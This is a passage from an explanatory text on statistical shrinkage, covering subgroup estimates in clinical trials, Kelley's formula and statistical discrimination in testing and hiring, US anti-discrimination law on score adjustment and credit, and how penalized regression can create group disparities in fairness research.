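The probability that belimumab benefits children reached 97.5 percent if w, the weight given to the adult data, was at least 0.55. The reviewers judged that weight reasonable, citing similar disease, similar drug levels in the blood and the same measure of response in both age groups. But the company ran this analysis after the trial, so the reviewers could know which weight would reach 97.5 percent before they judged what was reasonable. FDA now advises companies to plan such analyses in advance.

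The 97.5 percent can be roughly reconstructed from the published odds ratios. If the vague part of the prior counts as one patient in each arm, the children's data raise the weight on the adult results from 0.55 to about 0.88. The probability of benefit is nearly 100 percent under the adult part and about 81 percent under the vague part, so the combined probability is about 98 percent.

This calculation has a weakness. If the children had responded equally often on belimumab and placebo, the weight on the adult results would still have risen, to about 0.81, and the probability of benefit would have been about 91 percent. The vague part spreads its probability over so many possible effects that it gives little to any one of them, including no effect. The adult part therefore fits better unless the children's result is very different from the adults'.

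FDA also asks companies to check for prior-data conflict, which occurs when the results would be surprising if the prior were right. In a trial this small, the check can detect only large conflicts. Given the adult results, any odds ratio between about 0.66 and 4.1 in the children would have passed at the usual 5 percent level. In the draft, FDA therefore asks companies to repeat the analysis with different amounts of borrowing and to report how many patients' worth of data the prior contributes.

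### Letting a subgroup stand apart

The exchangeable–nonexchangeable model applies the mixture idea to each subgroup. It assumes that a subgroup's true effect comes from the common distribution with some probability, often one half, and otherwise from a vague distribution of its own. The final estimate is a weighted average of an ordinary shrunken estimate and one close to the raw result, with weights that depend on how well each distribution predicted that result.

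Suppose a drug's usual hazard ratio is 0.74 and true subgroup effects typically deviate from it by 0.1 on the log scale. One subgroup has a raw hazard ratio of 1.00, meaning no benefit, with a standard error of 0.15. Ordinary shrinkage gives an estimate of 0.81. The mixture, whose vague distribution has a standard deviation of 1, gives 0.88. If the subgroup were smaller, with a standard error of 0.3, the same raw result would raise the probability that it belongs with the others from a prior of 50 percent to 69 percent. The mixture therefore protects an unusual subgroup only if the subgroup is large enough for its data to distinguish it from the others.

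Global models can use a different safeguard, the regularized horseshoe prior. It pulls most subgroup differences strongly toward zero, but its long tails allow a few large, well-supported differences to be shrunk much less.

The simulations in *Unified implementation* included a subgroup in which the drug did not work. Shrinkage estimates had a lower mean squared error than raw estimates in every scenario. They also identified the subgroup without a benefit more efficiently, probably because shrinkage removes many false alarms from the other subgroups, even though it makes the subgroup without a benefit look more ordinary. Global models tended to have smaller errors but slightly more bias than models for one characteristic at a time, and their 95 percent intervals missed the true effect more often.

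A subgroup can be easy to identify and still get an inaccurate estimate. One set of simulations used trials with 500 patients and a planned effect of 0.35, for an outcome with a standard deviation of 1.2. In a trial like that, the estimate for a subgroup of 100 patients has a standard error of about 0.24. Suppose the drug does nothing for this subgroup, and the model is set to allow true subgroup effects to deviate from the average by about 0.1. The subgroup's shrunken estimate then averages 85 percent of the benefit that other patients get, and its mean squared error is 0.09, compared with 0.06 for the raw estimate. If the model allows deviations of 0.2, the error falls to 0.05, slightly better than the raw estimate, but the shrunken estimate still averages 59 percent of the other patients' benefit.

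### Reporting both estimates

Bornkamp and colleagues propose printing shrunken estimates beside raw ones in journal articles and drug labels. They also report objections from non-statistician colleagues. Some thought shrinkage could look like a deliberate attempt to make a drug's effects appear consistent, and others did not know which of the two estimates to use.

The Rinvoq Snapshot prints the response rates, but it gives the treatment difference only as a shrunken estimate. Among Black patients, 33 percent responded to Rinvoq and 45 percent to methotrexate, yet the listed treatment difference is plus 6 percent. According to a footnote, the figures may not match because the estimates take other subgroups into account. A separate column for the raw difference would show that the positive sign came from other patients' results.

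Which estimate to use depends partly on the decision. In another talk, Rothmann distinguishes evidence for a formal claim about a drug from evidence for treating one patient. His example is the choice between losartan and atenolol to reduce cardiovascular risk in Black patients. A regulator can decline to make a claim until the evidence is strong, but a doctor with only those two drugs to choose from must pick one now and needs the best available estimate, even if it is uncertain.

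## Test scores pulled toward a group's average

Clinical trials, surveys and neighborhood data give estimates for groups, but employers, colleges and lenders usually need an estimate for one person, which they base on that person's test score or record. A single score includes some luck, because an applicant may guess well or sleep badly the night before. Shrinkage corrects for part of that luck, but the most accurate version gives people from different groups different estimates even when their scores are the same.

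### Kelley's formula

The American psychologist Truman Kelley published the standard method in the 1920s:

best guess of true ability = reliability × observed score + (1 − reliability) × group average.

A person's true ability here is their average score over many equivalent versions of the test. Reliability is the share of the variance in a group's scores that comes from differences in true ability, so it serves as the reliability weight R for a single person's score.

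Suppose two applicants both score 600 on a test with a reliability of 0.8. The first belongs to a group that averages 550 and the second to a group that averages 450. The first applicant's estimate is 0.8 × 600 + 0.2 × 550 = 590, and the second's is 0.8 × 600 + 0.2 × 450 = 570.

The estimates differ because a score of 600 is more likely to include good luck if it comes from the second group. Suppose scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100. Someone with a true ability of 550 needs 50 points of good luck to score 600, and someone with a true ability of 650 needs 50 points of bad luck. Good and bad luck of that size are equally likely, but people at 550 outnumber people at 650 by more than six to one in the second group, compared with about two to one in the first.

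If the analyst instead shrinks both scores toward a common average of 500, both applicants get 580. Among people who score 600, that estimate is on average 10 points too low for the first group and 10 points too high for the second. In this example, the errors are the same at every score.

Using group targets is only slightly more accurate than using a common target. The typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) is about 45 points for the raw score, 41 with the common target and 40 with the group targets, so most of the benefit of shrinkage is available without knowing anyone's group. However, the common target makes estimates too low on average for the higher-scoring group and too high for the lower-scoring group, which understates the 100-point gap between them by 20 points.

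With the group targets, those 20 points become a direct disparity between the two applicants. The second applicant would have to score 625 to get the first one's estimate of 590. (A penalty in a prediction model can create the same disparity without any measurement error.)

### When the group average misleads

Kelley's formula is accurate only if the test measures both groups equally well. If the test understates the ability of everyone in the second group by 20 points, perhaps because some questions assume knowledge unrelated to the job, the correct estimate for the second applicant is 590, the same as for the first. An analyst can detect such a bias only by comparing the test scores with something else, such as later performance.

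The average must also describe the people who apply. If only the strongest members of the second group apply for a job, those applicants might average 530. With the same reliability, the second applicant's estimate would be 586 instead of 570. An employer who used the average for the whole population would underrate every applicant from the group.

Everyone also belongs to many groups. The second applicant could be grouped by sex, age, home town or former school. Each group has its own average, and Kelley's formula doesn't specify which one to use.

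### Statistical discrimination

Economists use the same formula to explain statistical discrimination, in which employers might treat groups differently without disliking any of them. An employer cannot observe how productive an applicant will be, so it combines a test score or other indicator with what it knows about the applicant's group.

Edmund Phelps proposed an influential theory of statistical discrimination in 1972. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, restated it as Kelley's formula, with the worker's wage equal to their estimated productivity. They made the strong assumption that employers know the true group averages, because competition should drive out firms that persistently misjudge workers. With a reliability of 0.8, an employer who believes a group's average is 50 points lower than it is will underrate every member by 10 points.

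For most of the paper, Phelps assumed that ability varies more among Black workers than among white workers, which makes the test more reliable for Black workers. Aigner and Cain found this implausible and cited evidence that the Scholastic Aptitude Test predicted college grades less reliably for Black students. They worked out what happens if a test is less reliable for one of two equally able groups.

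The table gives an example. Both groups average 500, but the reliability is 0.8 for one and 0.6 for the other.

| Score | Estimate, reliability 0.8 | Estimate, reliability 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 420 | 440 |
| 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 600 | 580 | 560 |

The less reliable test hurts high scorers and helps low scorers. The two groups still have the same average estimate, so if wages equal the estimates, they have the same average wage. Aigner and Cain reserved the term "economic discrimination" for unequal average pay between groups with equal average productivity, so this case does not meet their definition.

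Average pay can also become unequal when employers hire only people with high estimates. Suppose true ability has the same spread in both groups, about 89 points, and an employer hires everyone with an estimate of at least 600. About 13 percent of each group have a true ability that high. But the employer would hire 10.6 percent of the first group and only 7.5 percent of the second, because the second group's test is less reliable and its estimates therefore seldom fall far from the average. The less reliable test also raises the estimates of low scorers, but they gain nothing because the employer still does not hire them.

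Employers may also dislike uncertainty. In the example, true ability typically differs from the estimate by 40 points in the first group and 57 in the second. A cautious employer would therefore pay someone in the second group less than someone in the first with the same estimate.

Aigner and Cain doubted that this caution explains much. Large firms can absorb a few bad hires, less cautious employers would bid up the wages of the underpaid group, and a large penalty would give someone a reason to develop a better test. They put the wage gap between Black and white workers with equal schooling at perhaps 10 to 30 percent, which seemed too large for caution to explain. They concluded that statistical theories probably do not account for most discrimination in the labor market. *Racial Discrimination in the Labor Market*, a later review by Lang and Lehmann, likewise found that no single theory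 explains the racial gaps in both wages and employment.

### Equal scores or equal ability

The calculations so far compare people with the same score. Aigner and Cain also compared people with the same true ability. For someone with true ability q in a group that averages m, the estimate will on average be

R × q + (1 − R) × m.

Two people with a true ability of 600, one from each group, therefore get average estimates of 590 and 570. Kelley's formula underrates able people in both groups, but here the error is three times as large for the person in the lower-scoring group. Shrinking toward a common target would give both people an average estimate of 580.

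Kelley's formula is right on average for people with a given score in each group, but it gives equally able people from different groups different estimates. Aigner and Cain did not count this as economic discrimination, because each group's average pay still matches its average productivity. They still called it "profoundly disturbing" and hoped it would shrink as employers learned more about their workers.

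The conflict arose in practice at the US Employment Service, which used the General Aptitude Test Battery to decide which job seekers to refer to employers. The National Academies' *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting* explains that the agency converted each raw score into a percentile within the applicant's own group (Black, Hispanic or other). For one family of jobs, a Black applicant with a raw score of 283 and a white applicant with 327 both received a 70. Employers saw only the percentile, not the applicant's group.

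This adjustment works in the opposite direction from Kelley's, as the two applicants who scored 600 show.

| Method | Applicant from group averaging 550 | Applicant from group averaging 450 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 600 | 600 |
| Shrinkage toward common average | 580 | 580 |
| Shrinkage toward own group's average | 590 | 570 |
| Percentile within own group | 69 | 93 |

The National Academies committee that reviewed the program found that scores had an average correlation of only about 0.3 with supervisors' ratings of job performance, and somewhat less for Black workers. It also found that when a single equation was used to predict everyone's performance, its systematic errors more often overrated Black workers than underrated them. The error was slight at low scores and larger at high ones. A lower group average combined with a less reliable test would produce that pattern, so the finding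 supports Kelley's reasoning. But the supervisors' ratings may themselves be biased.

The committee illustrated the conflict with a study of 91 white and 45 Black carpenters, using arbitrary cutoffs for passing the test and for doing good work.

| | White carpenters | Black carpenters |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, good work | 60 | 8 |
| Passed, poor work | 9 | 5 |
| Failed, good work | 11 | 8 |
| Failed, poor work | 11 | 24 |

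Among carpenters who passed the test, 13 percent of the white carpenters and 38 percent of the Black carpenters did poor work, so by this measure the test was too generous to Black carpenters. But among those who did good work, 15 percent of the white carpenters and 50 percent of the Black carpenters had failed, so by this measure it was too harsh on Black carpenters. The numbers are small (only 13 Black carpenters passed), but the committee explained that the same conflict arises with other tests. A test can meet both standards only if it predicts perfectly or if scores and performance have the same joint distribution in every group.

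Applying Kelley's formula to the carpenters would raise the passing score for Black applicants. That would reduce the first disparity, but it could only add to the eight good workers who failed.

The committee gave more weight to the good workers whom the test would screen out. It recommended continuing some form of score adjustment, arguing that the test's errors should not fall more heavily on groups that already bear the effects of discrimination.

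### For and against using the group average

The best argument for Kelley's formula is that every applicant has an interest in an accurate estimate. Estimates that ignore group membership still contain errors, and those errors systematically favor one group over the other. If one job is open and both applicants scored 600, the first has about a 64 percent chance of being the more able. An employer who chooses between them by coin toss passes over the more promising candidate half the time, and the first applicant could fairly object.

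Defenders can add that nobody is judged purely as an individual. A test score is evidence of ability only because other people with similar scores turned out to be able. Aigner and Cain asked whether a person's age or test score is only their "own" characteristic or also refers to everyone else with that value. If it is acceptable to generalize from people with the same score, it is not obvious why it should be wrong to generalize from people with the same score and background.

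One answer is that applicants can affect their scores by studying but can do almost nothing about their group's average. The second applicant earned 600 and gets a lower estimate because of how other people did. In about 36 percent of such pairs, the second applicant is more able, but an employer who follows Kelley's formula will always choose the first.

If the second group's average is low because its schools were worse, an applicant from that group who scored 600 has already overcome that disadvantage, and shrinkage toward the group average imposes part of it again. Shrinkage can also discourage effort. When the test is less reliable for one group, an extra 10 points of true ability might raise the estimate by an average of 6 points in that group and 8 in the other, so its members have less to gain from training.

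For hiring and admissions, the objection seems stronger than the argument from accuracy, because there is usually a better way to improve accuracy. If both applicants take a second, equally reliable test, the reliability of their average score rises to 0.89. With a common target, the typical error then falls from 41 to about 30 points, whereas using group averages with only one test would reduce it to 40. Even someone who insists on group targets should want the second test, because it cuts the direct disparity from 20 to 11 points.

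This reply is weaker when there is no further evidence about the individual. For example, an employer who offers a lifetime pension knows very little about how long any particular worker will live.

### The limits in US law

The US Supreme Court ruled on that case in *City of Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978). The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power required its 2,000 female employees to contribute more to their pensions than its 10,000 male employees. The Court accepted that women live longer on average and that their pensions therefore cost more, but it found the higher contributions illegal under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which prohibits employment discrimination. According to LSD.law's study guide *City of Los Angeles Department of Water v. Manhart*, the decision established that even a true generalization about a class does not justify treating individuals merely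 as parts of it.

In Kelley's formula, R was close to zero in this case, and the prediction came almost entirely from the group average. Using the group improves accuracy most when R is this low, so the ruling leaves little room to defend smaller adjustments by sex by arguing that they are accurate.

Section 106 of the Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits employers from adjusting the scores of employment tests, using different cutoffs or otherwise altering the results on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The ban followed a dispute over the Employment Service's percentiles, which a senior Justice Department official had attacked as intentional racial discrimination. But its wording covers adjustments in either direction, so it bars employers from shrinking scores toward racial averages as well as from converting them to racial percentiles. Shrinking everyone's score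 toward the same average does not use group membership.

*Personnel Selection, Placement, and Classification*, a Portland State University course outline, describes a narrower reading of the ban held by some specialists. Under this reading, employers may consider group membership if doing so makes a test more accurate without increasing its adverse impact (the extent to which it screens out protected groups). The text of the ban in the U.S. Code (1995) contains no such exception. Kelley's formula would usually not qualify for it anyway, because the formula lowers the estimates of high scorers from lower-scoring groups.

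The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* generally bars lenders from considering race, color, religion, national origin or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction. A statistically sound scoring system may, however, use age as a predictor, as long as applicants aged 62 or older do not lose points for their age. A lender could therefore shrink its estimates for 25-year-olds toward the average for their age group, but could not do the same by sex.

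For certain kinds of income, the rules come close to explicitly forbidding Kelley's method. When a lender assesses the reliability of income from part-time work, alimony, retirement benefits or public assistance, it must base the assessment on the applicant's actual circumstances, not on "statistical measures derived from a group". A lender also may not use statistics on how likely any category of people is to have children.

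In 2026 the Bureau narrowed these protections but kept the ban on using race or sex directly. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026) reports that the Bureau proposed the change in November 2025 and published the final rule on April 22, 2026, effective July 21. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the rule removed the "effects test", under which a neutral policy could count as discrimination because of its results. It also barred lenders from using race, color, national origin or sex to define who qualifies for special credit programs.

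The end of the effects test matters for shrinkage toward averages of groups that aren't defined by a protected characteristic. Suppose a lender pulls each applicant's estimate toward the average for their neighborhood, and this lowers the estimates of reliable Black borrowers in poor areas. These borrowers could previously have challenged the practice because of its effect, but now they would have to show that the lender designed or applied the neighborhood average as a proxy for race, intending to disadvantage them.

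The Bureau expects the rule to reduce lenders' costs but, according to GAO, also acknowledged that some consumers may face weaker legal protection or greater barriers to credit. Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that in August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission likewise stopped enforcing claims based on discriminatory effects.

On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and an association of community developers in Massachusetts sued to overturn the credit rule. They object that the old rule barred policies with discriminatory effects only if they had no legitimate business justification (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). It was the second suit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

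## Penalised prediction models and the group term

Kelley's formula gives two people from different groups different estimates for the same score because a score includes luck. A penalty can create the same kind of disparity even when the records contain no luck and one rule holds for everyone. Analysts use penalties because a model with many predictors and limited data otherwise fits noise, and shrinking the slopes usually makes predictions for new people more accurate. The disparity can arise when the model also has a group term, a coefficient that raises or lowers the predictions for everyone in a group.

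### How a shrunken slope creates a group gap

Suppose a college predicts applicants' exam results from a record x, and the true result is 10x for everyone. Groups A and B are the same size, and their records average 5 and 3, so their true results average 50 and 30. The analyst fits one slope for both groups and a separate intercept for each. A ridge penalty shrinks the slope from 10 to 8 but does not apply to the intercepts.

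An unpenalized intercept takes whatever value makes the group's average prediction correct:

intercept = average result − fitted slope × average record.

Under the true rule, the average result is the true slope times the average record. The intercept is therefore (true slope − fitted slope) × average record, and subtracting one group's intercept from the other's gives

gap between intercepts = (true slope − fitted slope) × difference in average records.

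In the example, this is (10 − 8) × (5 − 3) = 4. Group A's intercept is 10 and group B's is 6. Two applicants with x = 4 should both get 40, but the one from group A gets 42 and the one from group B gets 38.

When the model gives the record less weight, group membership makes up part of the difference because it is the only other information in the model. The predictions are exactly those of Kelley's formula with a reliability of 0.8. But Kelley's formula corrects for luck, and there is none here, so the 4-point direct disparity is an error.

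With several predictors, each one adds (true slope − fitted slope) × difference in averages to the gap, and contributions in opposite directions cancel. Twenty predictors that each contribute 0.2 points in the same direction would produce the same 4-point gap, although no single slope would look badly wrong.

The error can also mislead an audit. *Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models under Demographic Parity Constraint* (Tierny, Charpentier and Hu, 2025) splits a linear model's group differences into a direct part from the group term, an indirect part from correlated predictors, and an interaction between the two, each measured as a share of the variance between groups. Under the true rule in the example, the indirect part is 100 percent. In the penalised model it is 64 percent, with 4 percent direct and 32 percent interaction. An auditor would wrongly conclude that group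 membership itself affects results.

### Removing or penalizing the group term

Without a group term, the model fits one line for everyone. The line passes through the overall averages (x = 4, result 40) and has a slope of 8, so its intercept is 8. Both applicants now get a prediction of 40. But the predicted group averages are 48 and 32, a gap of 16 points, when the true gap is 20.

A penalty on the group term gives a result between these two. In the table, the slope stays at 8 and only the group term varies.

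| Group term | x = 4, group A | x = 4, group B | Average, group A | Average, group B | Direct disparity | Understated gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalized | 42 | 38 | 50 | 30 | 4 | 0 |
| Shrunk by half | 41 | 39 | 49 | 31 | 2 | 2 |
| Removed | 40 | 40 | 48 | 32 | 0 | 4 |

Changing the group term only moves error between the last two columns, as changing the target does in Kelley's formula. The two columns still add up to 4 unless the slope moves closer to 10.

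The slope also depends on how the model treats the group term. Without a group term, the difference between the groups helps to estimate the slope. If records have a standard deviation of 2 within each group, the penalty that gave a slope of 8 now gives one of 8.33, and the predicted gap is 16.7 points instead of 16.

Software often applies the same penalty to every coefficient, including the group term. The next table shows the effect of this in the example, with the group term coded as +1 for group A and −1 for group B. The penalty per person is λ divided by the number of people.

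| Penalty per person | Slope | Direct disparity | Predicted gap (true gap 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 8.97 | 1.4 | 19.3 |
| 1 | 8.18 | 1.8 | 18.2 |
| 2 | 7.00 | 2.0 | 16.0 |
| 10 | 3.29 | 1.2 | 7.8 |

As the penalty increases, the direct disparity rises at first, because the slope shrinks and the model relies more on group membership. It falls again once the penalty is strong enough to suppress the group term too. The predicted gap shrinks throughout.

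Analysts usually choose the penalty that predicts best, and this penalty can be strong enough to increase the model's reliance on irrelevant features. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, studied ridge regressions with one useful set of features and another that is merely correlated with it. They proved that the penalty with the lowest test error lies in a range where a stronger penalty increases reliance on the second set. A slightly weaker penalty would therefore reduce that reliance but make predictions somewhat less accurate.

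### When more data help

The disparity shrinks with more data because the penalty acts like a fixed number of imaginary observations. Suppose the college fits its model to 100 applicants with a total penalty of λ = 100 and unpenalised intercepts. The slope is 8 and the direct disparity is 4 points. With 1,000 applicants and the same λ, the slope is 9.76 and the disparity is about half a point. With 10,000 applicants, the disparity is about 0.05 points. Halving the penalty for the original 100 applicants would reduce the disparity to 2.2 points.

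This assumes that λ stays fixed as the data grow. Some programs average the squared error over people before adding the penalty, so the same λ shrinks the slope just as much in a large sample as in a small one. In those programs, the disparity fades with more data only if the analyst also lowers λ.

More data do not correct a slope flattened by noisy records. In *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, Khani and Liang (2019) analyzed regressions with unlimited data, the same true rule for both groups and equally noisy records. They proved that a model without a group term misstates the group averages, while a model with one treats people with the same true characteristics differently. The sizes of both effects follow the formula above, except that noise flattens the slope instead of a penalty. Leaving out a relevant predictor has the same effect as making it infinitely noisy.

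They tested this on crime rates in US communities, secondary school students' final grades, and law students' grades. As they added noise, a model without a group term increasingly misjudged one group relative to the other, except when they compared male and female law students, whose average records were similar. This exception fits the formula, in which the gap is proportional to the difference in average records.

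Khani and Liang also found that a group term makes a disparity last longer. Suppose group B's average record rises to 5, so the groups no longer differ. A model without a group term immediately gives them equal average predictions. The old model with separate intercepts still predicts 4 points less for every member of group B than for a member of group A with the same record. If the college retrains the model as new applicants arrive, the disparity fades roughly in proportion to the share of old data. After nine new batches, each the same size as the original, about a tenth of the disparity would remain.

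### A remedy from research on treatment effects

Statisticians who estimate treatment effects have the same problem, with "treated" and "untreated" as the two groups. Hahn, Carvalho and colleagues (2016), in *Regularization and confounding in linear regression for treatment effect estimation*, call it regularization-induced confounding. They derive a general formula for the bias in an unpenalized coefficient when a ridge penalty applies to all the others. The bias does not depend on the coefficient's true value, so it is the same whether the true group effect is large or zero.

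In one of their simulations, with 1,000 observations and a true effect of 0.1, ordinary shrinkage overestimated the effect by 0.048 on average. Its intervals contained the true value in only 35 percent of runs, compared with 96 percent for a regression without shrinkage. They were also less than half as wide as the regression's, which would have made the biased estimate look precise.

In Hahn and colleagues' remedy, the analyst first predicts treatment, or group membership, from the other predictors. The outcome model then includes only the part of membership that this prediction leaves unexplained. That part is unrelated to the record, so it cannot make up for a shrunken slope. In the simulation, the remedy cut the bias to 0.002.

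In the college example, the remedy would estimate a group effect of zero, and both applicants with x = 4 would get 40. But the slope would still be 8.33, so the model would understate the gap between the groups. Unlike dropping the group term, the remedy can detect a real group effect.

*Bayesian regression tree models for causal inference* (2017) recommends a related step, routinely adding each person's estimated probability of treatment as another predictor. *Bayesian Mediation Analysis for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) uses the same step and still calls the problem a well-known challenge. Fairness research could use these remedies directly because the algebra is identical.

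### Too few favorable predictions

The predictions so far have been numbers, but many models predict yes or no, such as whether someone will repay a loan. Regularization is the general term for penalties and other limits on a model's complexity. In *Underestimation Bias and Underfitting in Machine Learning*, Cunningham and Delany (2020) asked whether it makes yes-or-no models predict too few favorable outcomes for a minority. Their underestimation score divides the share of a group that the model predicts will have the favorable outcome by the share that actually has it. A score below 1 means the model predicts too few favorable outcomes for that group.

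The first experiment used the Adult dataset of 48,842 US census records, in which 30 percent of men and 11 percent of women earned more than $50,000. It compared two versions of a model that adds up small decision trees. The version with 50 trees was 86 percent accurate, and the version with five was 85 percent accurate. Both predicted too few high earners, especially among women, but the five-tree version was worse, putting only 6 percent of women above $50,000, a difference that the accuracy figures barely show.

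In data on reoffending, the simpler model was more accurate on new cases. It also underpredicted reoffending more, particularly for white defendants, who reoffended less often than others. Underestimation helped white defendants here because the rarer outcome, reoffending, was the unfavorable one.

These two comparisons varied the size of the model, whereas Cunningham and Delany varied a penalty on the size of a neural network's weights, in two datasets of 403 and 440 cases. They added an artificial group label that applied to 30 percent of the unfavorable cases and 15 percent of the favorable ones. Strong penalties made the network predict too few favorable outcomes overall and even fewer for the artificial group. When the label was equally common in both outcomes, the group fared about the same as everyone else.

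Yes-or-no predictions can exaggerate the effect of shrinkage. Suppose a tenth of a group's members have a 60 percent chance of the favorable outcome and the rest have a 5 percent chance, so 10.5 percent of the group will have it. A model that used these probabilities and predicted "yes" above 50 percent would predict yes for 10 percent of the group. Shrinking every probability 30 percent of the way toward a population average of 24 percent lowers the 60 percent to 49.2 percent. The model then predicts yes for nobody, and a lender using its yes-or-no predictions would reject the whole group. But the group's average predicted probability rises from 10.5 to 14.6 percent, so a lender using the probabilities themselves would be slightly too generous to the group.

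Blanzeisky and Cunningham (2021), in *Algorithmic Factors Influencing Bias in Machine Learning*, repeated the test on simulated college admissions with four kinds of model. Underestimation grew with stronger regularization in all four. It also grew when they added noise to the applicants' scores or made the disadvantaged group or the favorable outcome rarer.

They tried several remedies. Choosing the model's settings with underestimation in mind improved it by only 2 percent. Copying admitted applicants from the favored group and relabeling them as members of the disadvantaged group worked better, but the result depended heavily on the number of copies. When they doubled the number of admitted applicants in the disadvantaged group, the underestimation score ranged from 0.21 to 3.3, depending on the makeup of the data. When they tuned the number of copies, the score came close to 1 and accuracy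 rose from 60.3 to 62.8 percent. Relabeling trains the model as if admitted applicants looked the same in both groups, so it is a good idea only if they do.

### A theory of bias amplification

Experiments like these cover only the models and data they test. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) derives formulas for ridge regression and a simplified neural network. It defines bias as the difference between two groups in the size of a model's errors. It then divides the bias of one model trained on both groups by the bias found when each group has its own model. A ratio above 1 means the shared model amplifies the bias.

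The theory predicts that amplification can occur even if the groups are equally large and the data contain no misleading correlations. The effect of the penalty depends on the size of the model:

- **Strong penalty:** the ratio is close to 1 for models of any size.
- **Weaker penalty, more parameters than training examples:** the ratio is generally above 1 and rises as the penalty weakens.
- **Weaker penalty, fewer parameters than examples:** the ratio is generally below 1 and falls as the penalty weakens.
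- **About as many parameters as examples:** the ratio first falls below 1 and then rises above it, so a moderate penalty may be best.

Simulated data closely matched the formulas. A more realistic test used images of handwritten digits, randomly colored red or green. Neural networks had to tell low digits from high ones, but 5 percent of the red digits and 25 percent of the green digits were mislabeled. As the theory predicted, a shared network trained on both colors had similar error rates for each, while networks trained separately on each color differed much more. The red digits' cleaner labels helped the shared network classify the green ones.

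Under a strong penalty, one group's errors can be much larger than the other's even when the ratio is 1. Such a penalty makes every model predict almost the same value for everyone, so training on the groups together or separately makes no difference. The theory assumes that the predictors have the same average in both groups, which excludes the intercept gap in the college example. It explains differences that come from the spread of the predictors, the noise in the outcomes and the true rules. It also requires roughly normal data with no missing values. The color of a digit is also a poor stand-in for a demographic group.

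### What later tests found

The 2020 and 2021 results came from small datasets and deliberately strong penalties. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026), the largest test of ordinary training choices since then, compared models on seven image datasets, including faces and skin lesions. Weight decay, the usual form of the ridge penalty in neural networks, affected group disparities less than several other choices, including the training algorithm and its learning rate, which had clear effects. Most specialized fairness methods did not reliably beat a carefully tuned ordinary model, though varying the training images often improved both fairness and accuracy.

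This does not contradict Cunningham and Delany. A penalty tuned for accuracy on thousands of images causes much less shrinkage than one that an experimenter raises until a network trained on a few hundred cases underfits.

Weight decay can worsen predictions for very rare cases even in large models. In *The Fair Language Model Paradox*, Pinto, Galanti and Balestriero (2024) trained language models of up to 3 billion parameters on film reviews with different amounts of weight decay. Raising it from 0 to 1 increased the average training loss only from 0.051 to 0.068. When every distinct token (a word or part of a word) counted equally, the loss rose from 0.066 to 0.163, because it increased most for rare tokens. Pinto and colleagues suggest that this favors the language of majority groups, but they did not test it on text from different groups. Average accuracy per token fell by less than a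 tenth of a percentage point, so the models mostly became less confident rather than less accurate.

### Penalizing group differences on purpose

The fairness penalty in *Achieving Fairness with a Simple Ridge Penalty*, by Scutari, Panero and Proissl, applies only to the coefficients of sensitive attributes such as sex or race. The user sets a limit, r, on the share of explained variation that may come from those attributes. The method first removes the part of every other predictor that the sensitive attributes can explain, then makes the penalty just strong enough to meet the limit.

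The first step changes what the penalty does. In the college example, this step replaces each record with its distance from the group's average, so the group term now accounts for the whole 20-point gap. Penalizing the group term brings the groups' average predictions closer together but gives different predictions to applicants from different groups who have the same record. The table assumes that records have a standard deviation of 2 within each group.

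| Limit r | Average, group A | Average, group B | x = 4, group A | x = 4, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 or more | 50 | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| 0.05 | 44.6 | 35.4 | 34.6 | 45.4 |
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 30 | 50 |

With r = 0, the method achieves statistical parity, meaning predictions are unrelated to group membership. But the applicant from group B now gets 20 points more than the applicant from group A with the same record. Like the Employment Service's percentiles, the method compares people only with others in their own group.

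In tests on six datasets, the method predicted at least as well as two rivals at the same level of fairness. Scutari and colleagues also found a flaw in the published evaluation of one rival. Its designers had used a ridge regression to remove the sensitive attributes' influence from the other predictors, but the penalty shrank the regression coefficients, so some of that influence remained. In an example with three sensitive attributes, this distorted the measure of fairness by 3 to 5 percent under strict limits and by up to 16 percent under a looser one.

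Other methods penalise any statistical dependence between predictions and protected attributes. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (Lee, Antonio and colleagues, 2025) proposes one that handles several attributes at once, including continuous ones such as age. It is meant to equalise predictions for combinations of groups, such as African-American women, as well as for each group separately. The training data must include the protected attributes, but the finished model does not need them as inputs. This matters for European insurers, who may not use gender to set prices.

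A model that does not use group membership as an input cannot create a direct disparity, so it has to narrow the gap by giving less weight to predictors that differ between groups. In the college example, halving the gap would mean halving the slope from 10 to 5. An applicant with x = 7 would then get 55 instead of 70 in either group, so much of the loss would fall on the strongest applicants.

A fairness penalty may also fail to make predictions more equal. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) tested a range of regularization strengths, and none reduced disparity below the baseline.

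### When narrowing a gap is an error

Whether a model should narrow a gap depends first on whether the outcome data are accurate. Scutari and colleagues recommend statistical parity when there is no reliable ground truth. If managers paid women less than equally productive men, a model that perfectly predicted past salaries would continue the practice. The gap in the data then partly reflects unfair treatment, and the aim is to narrow it. Narrowing a gap can also be the aim when the data are accurate but a law or policy requires different groups to get similar prices or chances.

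Narrowing the gap is an error when the outcome is well measured and people need accurate predictions. Suppose the 20-point gap in the example were a real difference in reading skill, and a school used the predictions to assign extra lessons. The model without a group term would predict an average of 32 for group B instead of 30, and some pupils who needed lessons would have predicted scores too high to qualify.

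An ordinary penalty works the same way in all these cases. It narrows the gap by an amount that depends on the sample size, the noise and the number of predictors, none of which indicates how much of the gap is unjust. An analyst who wants more equal predictions should therefore set the degree of equality explicitly, as Scutari and colleagues do with r, and choose the penalty on the other slopes separately.

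## One pooled model or a separate model for each group

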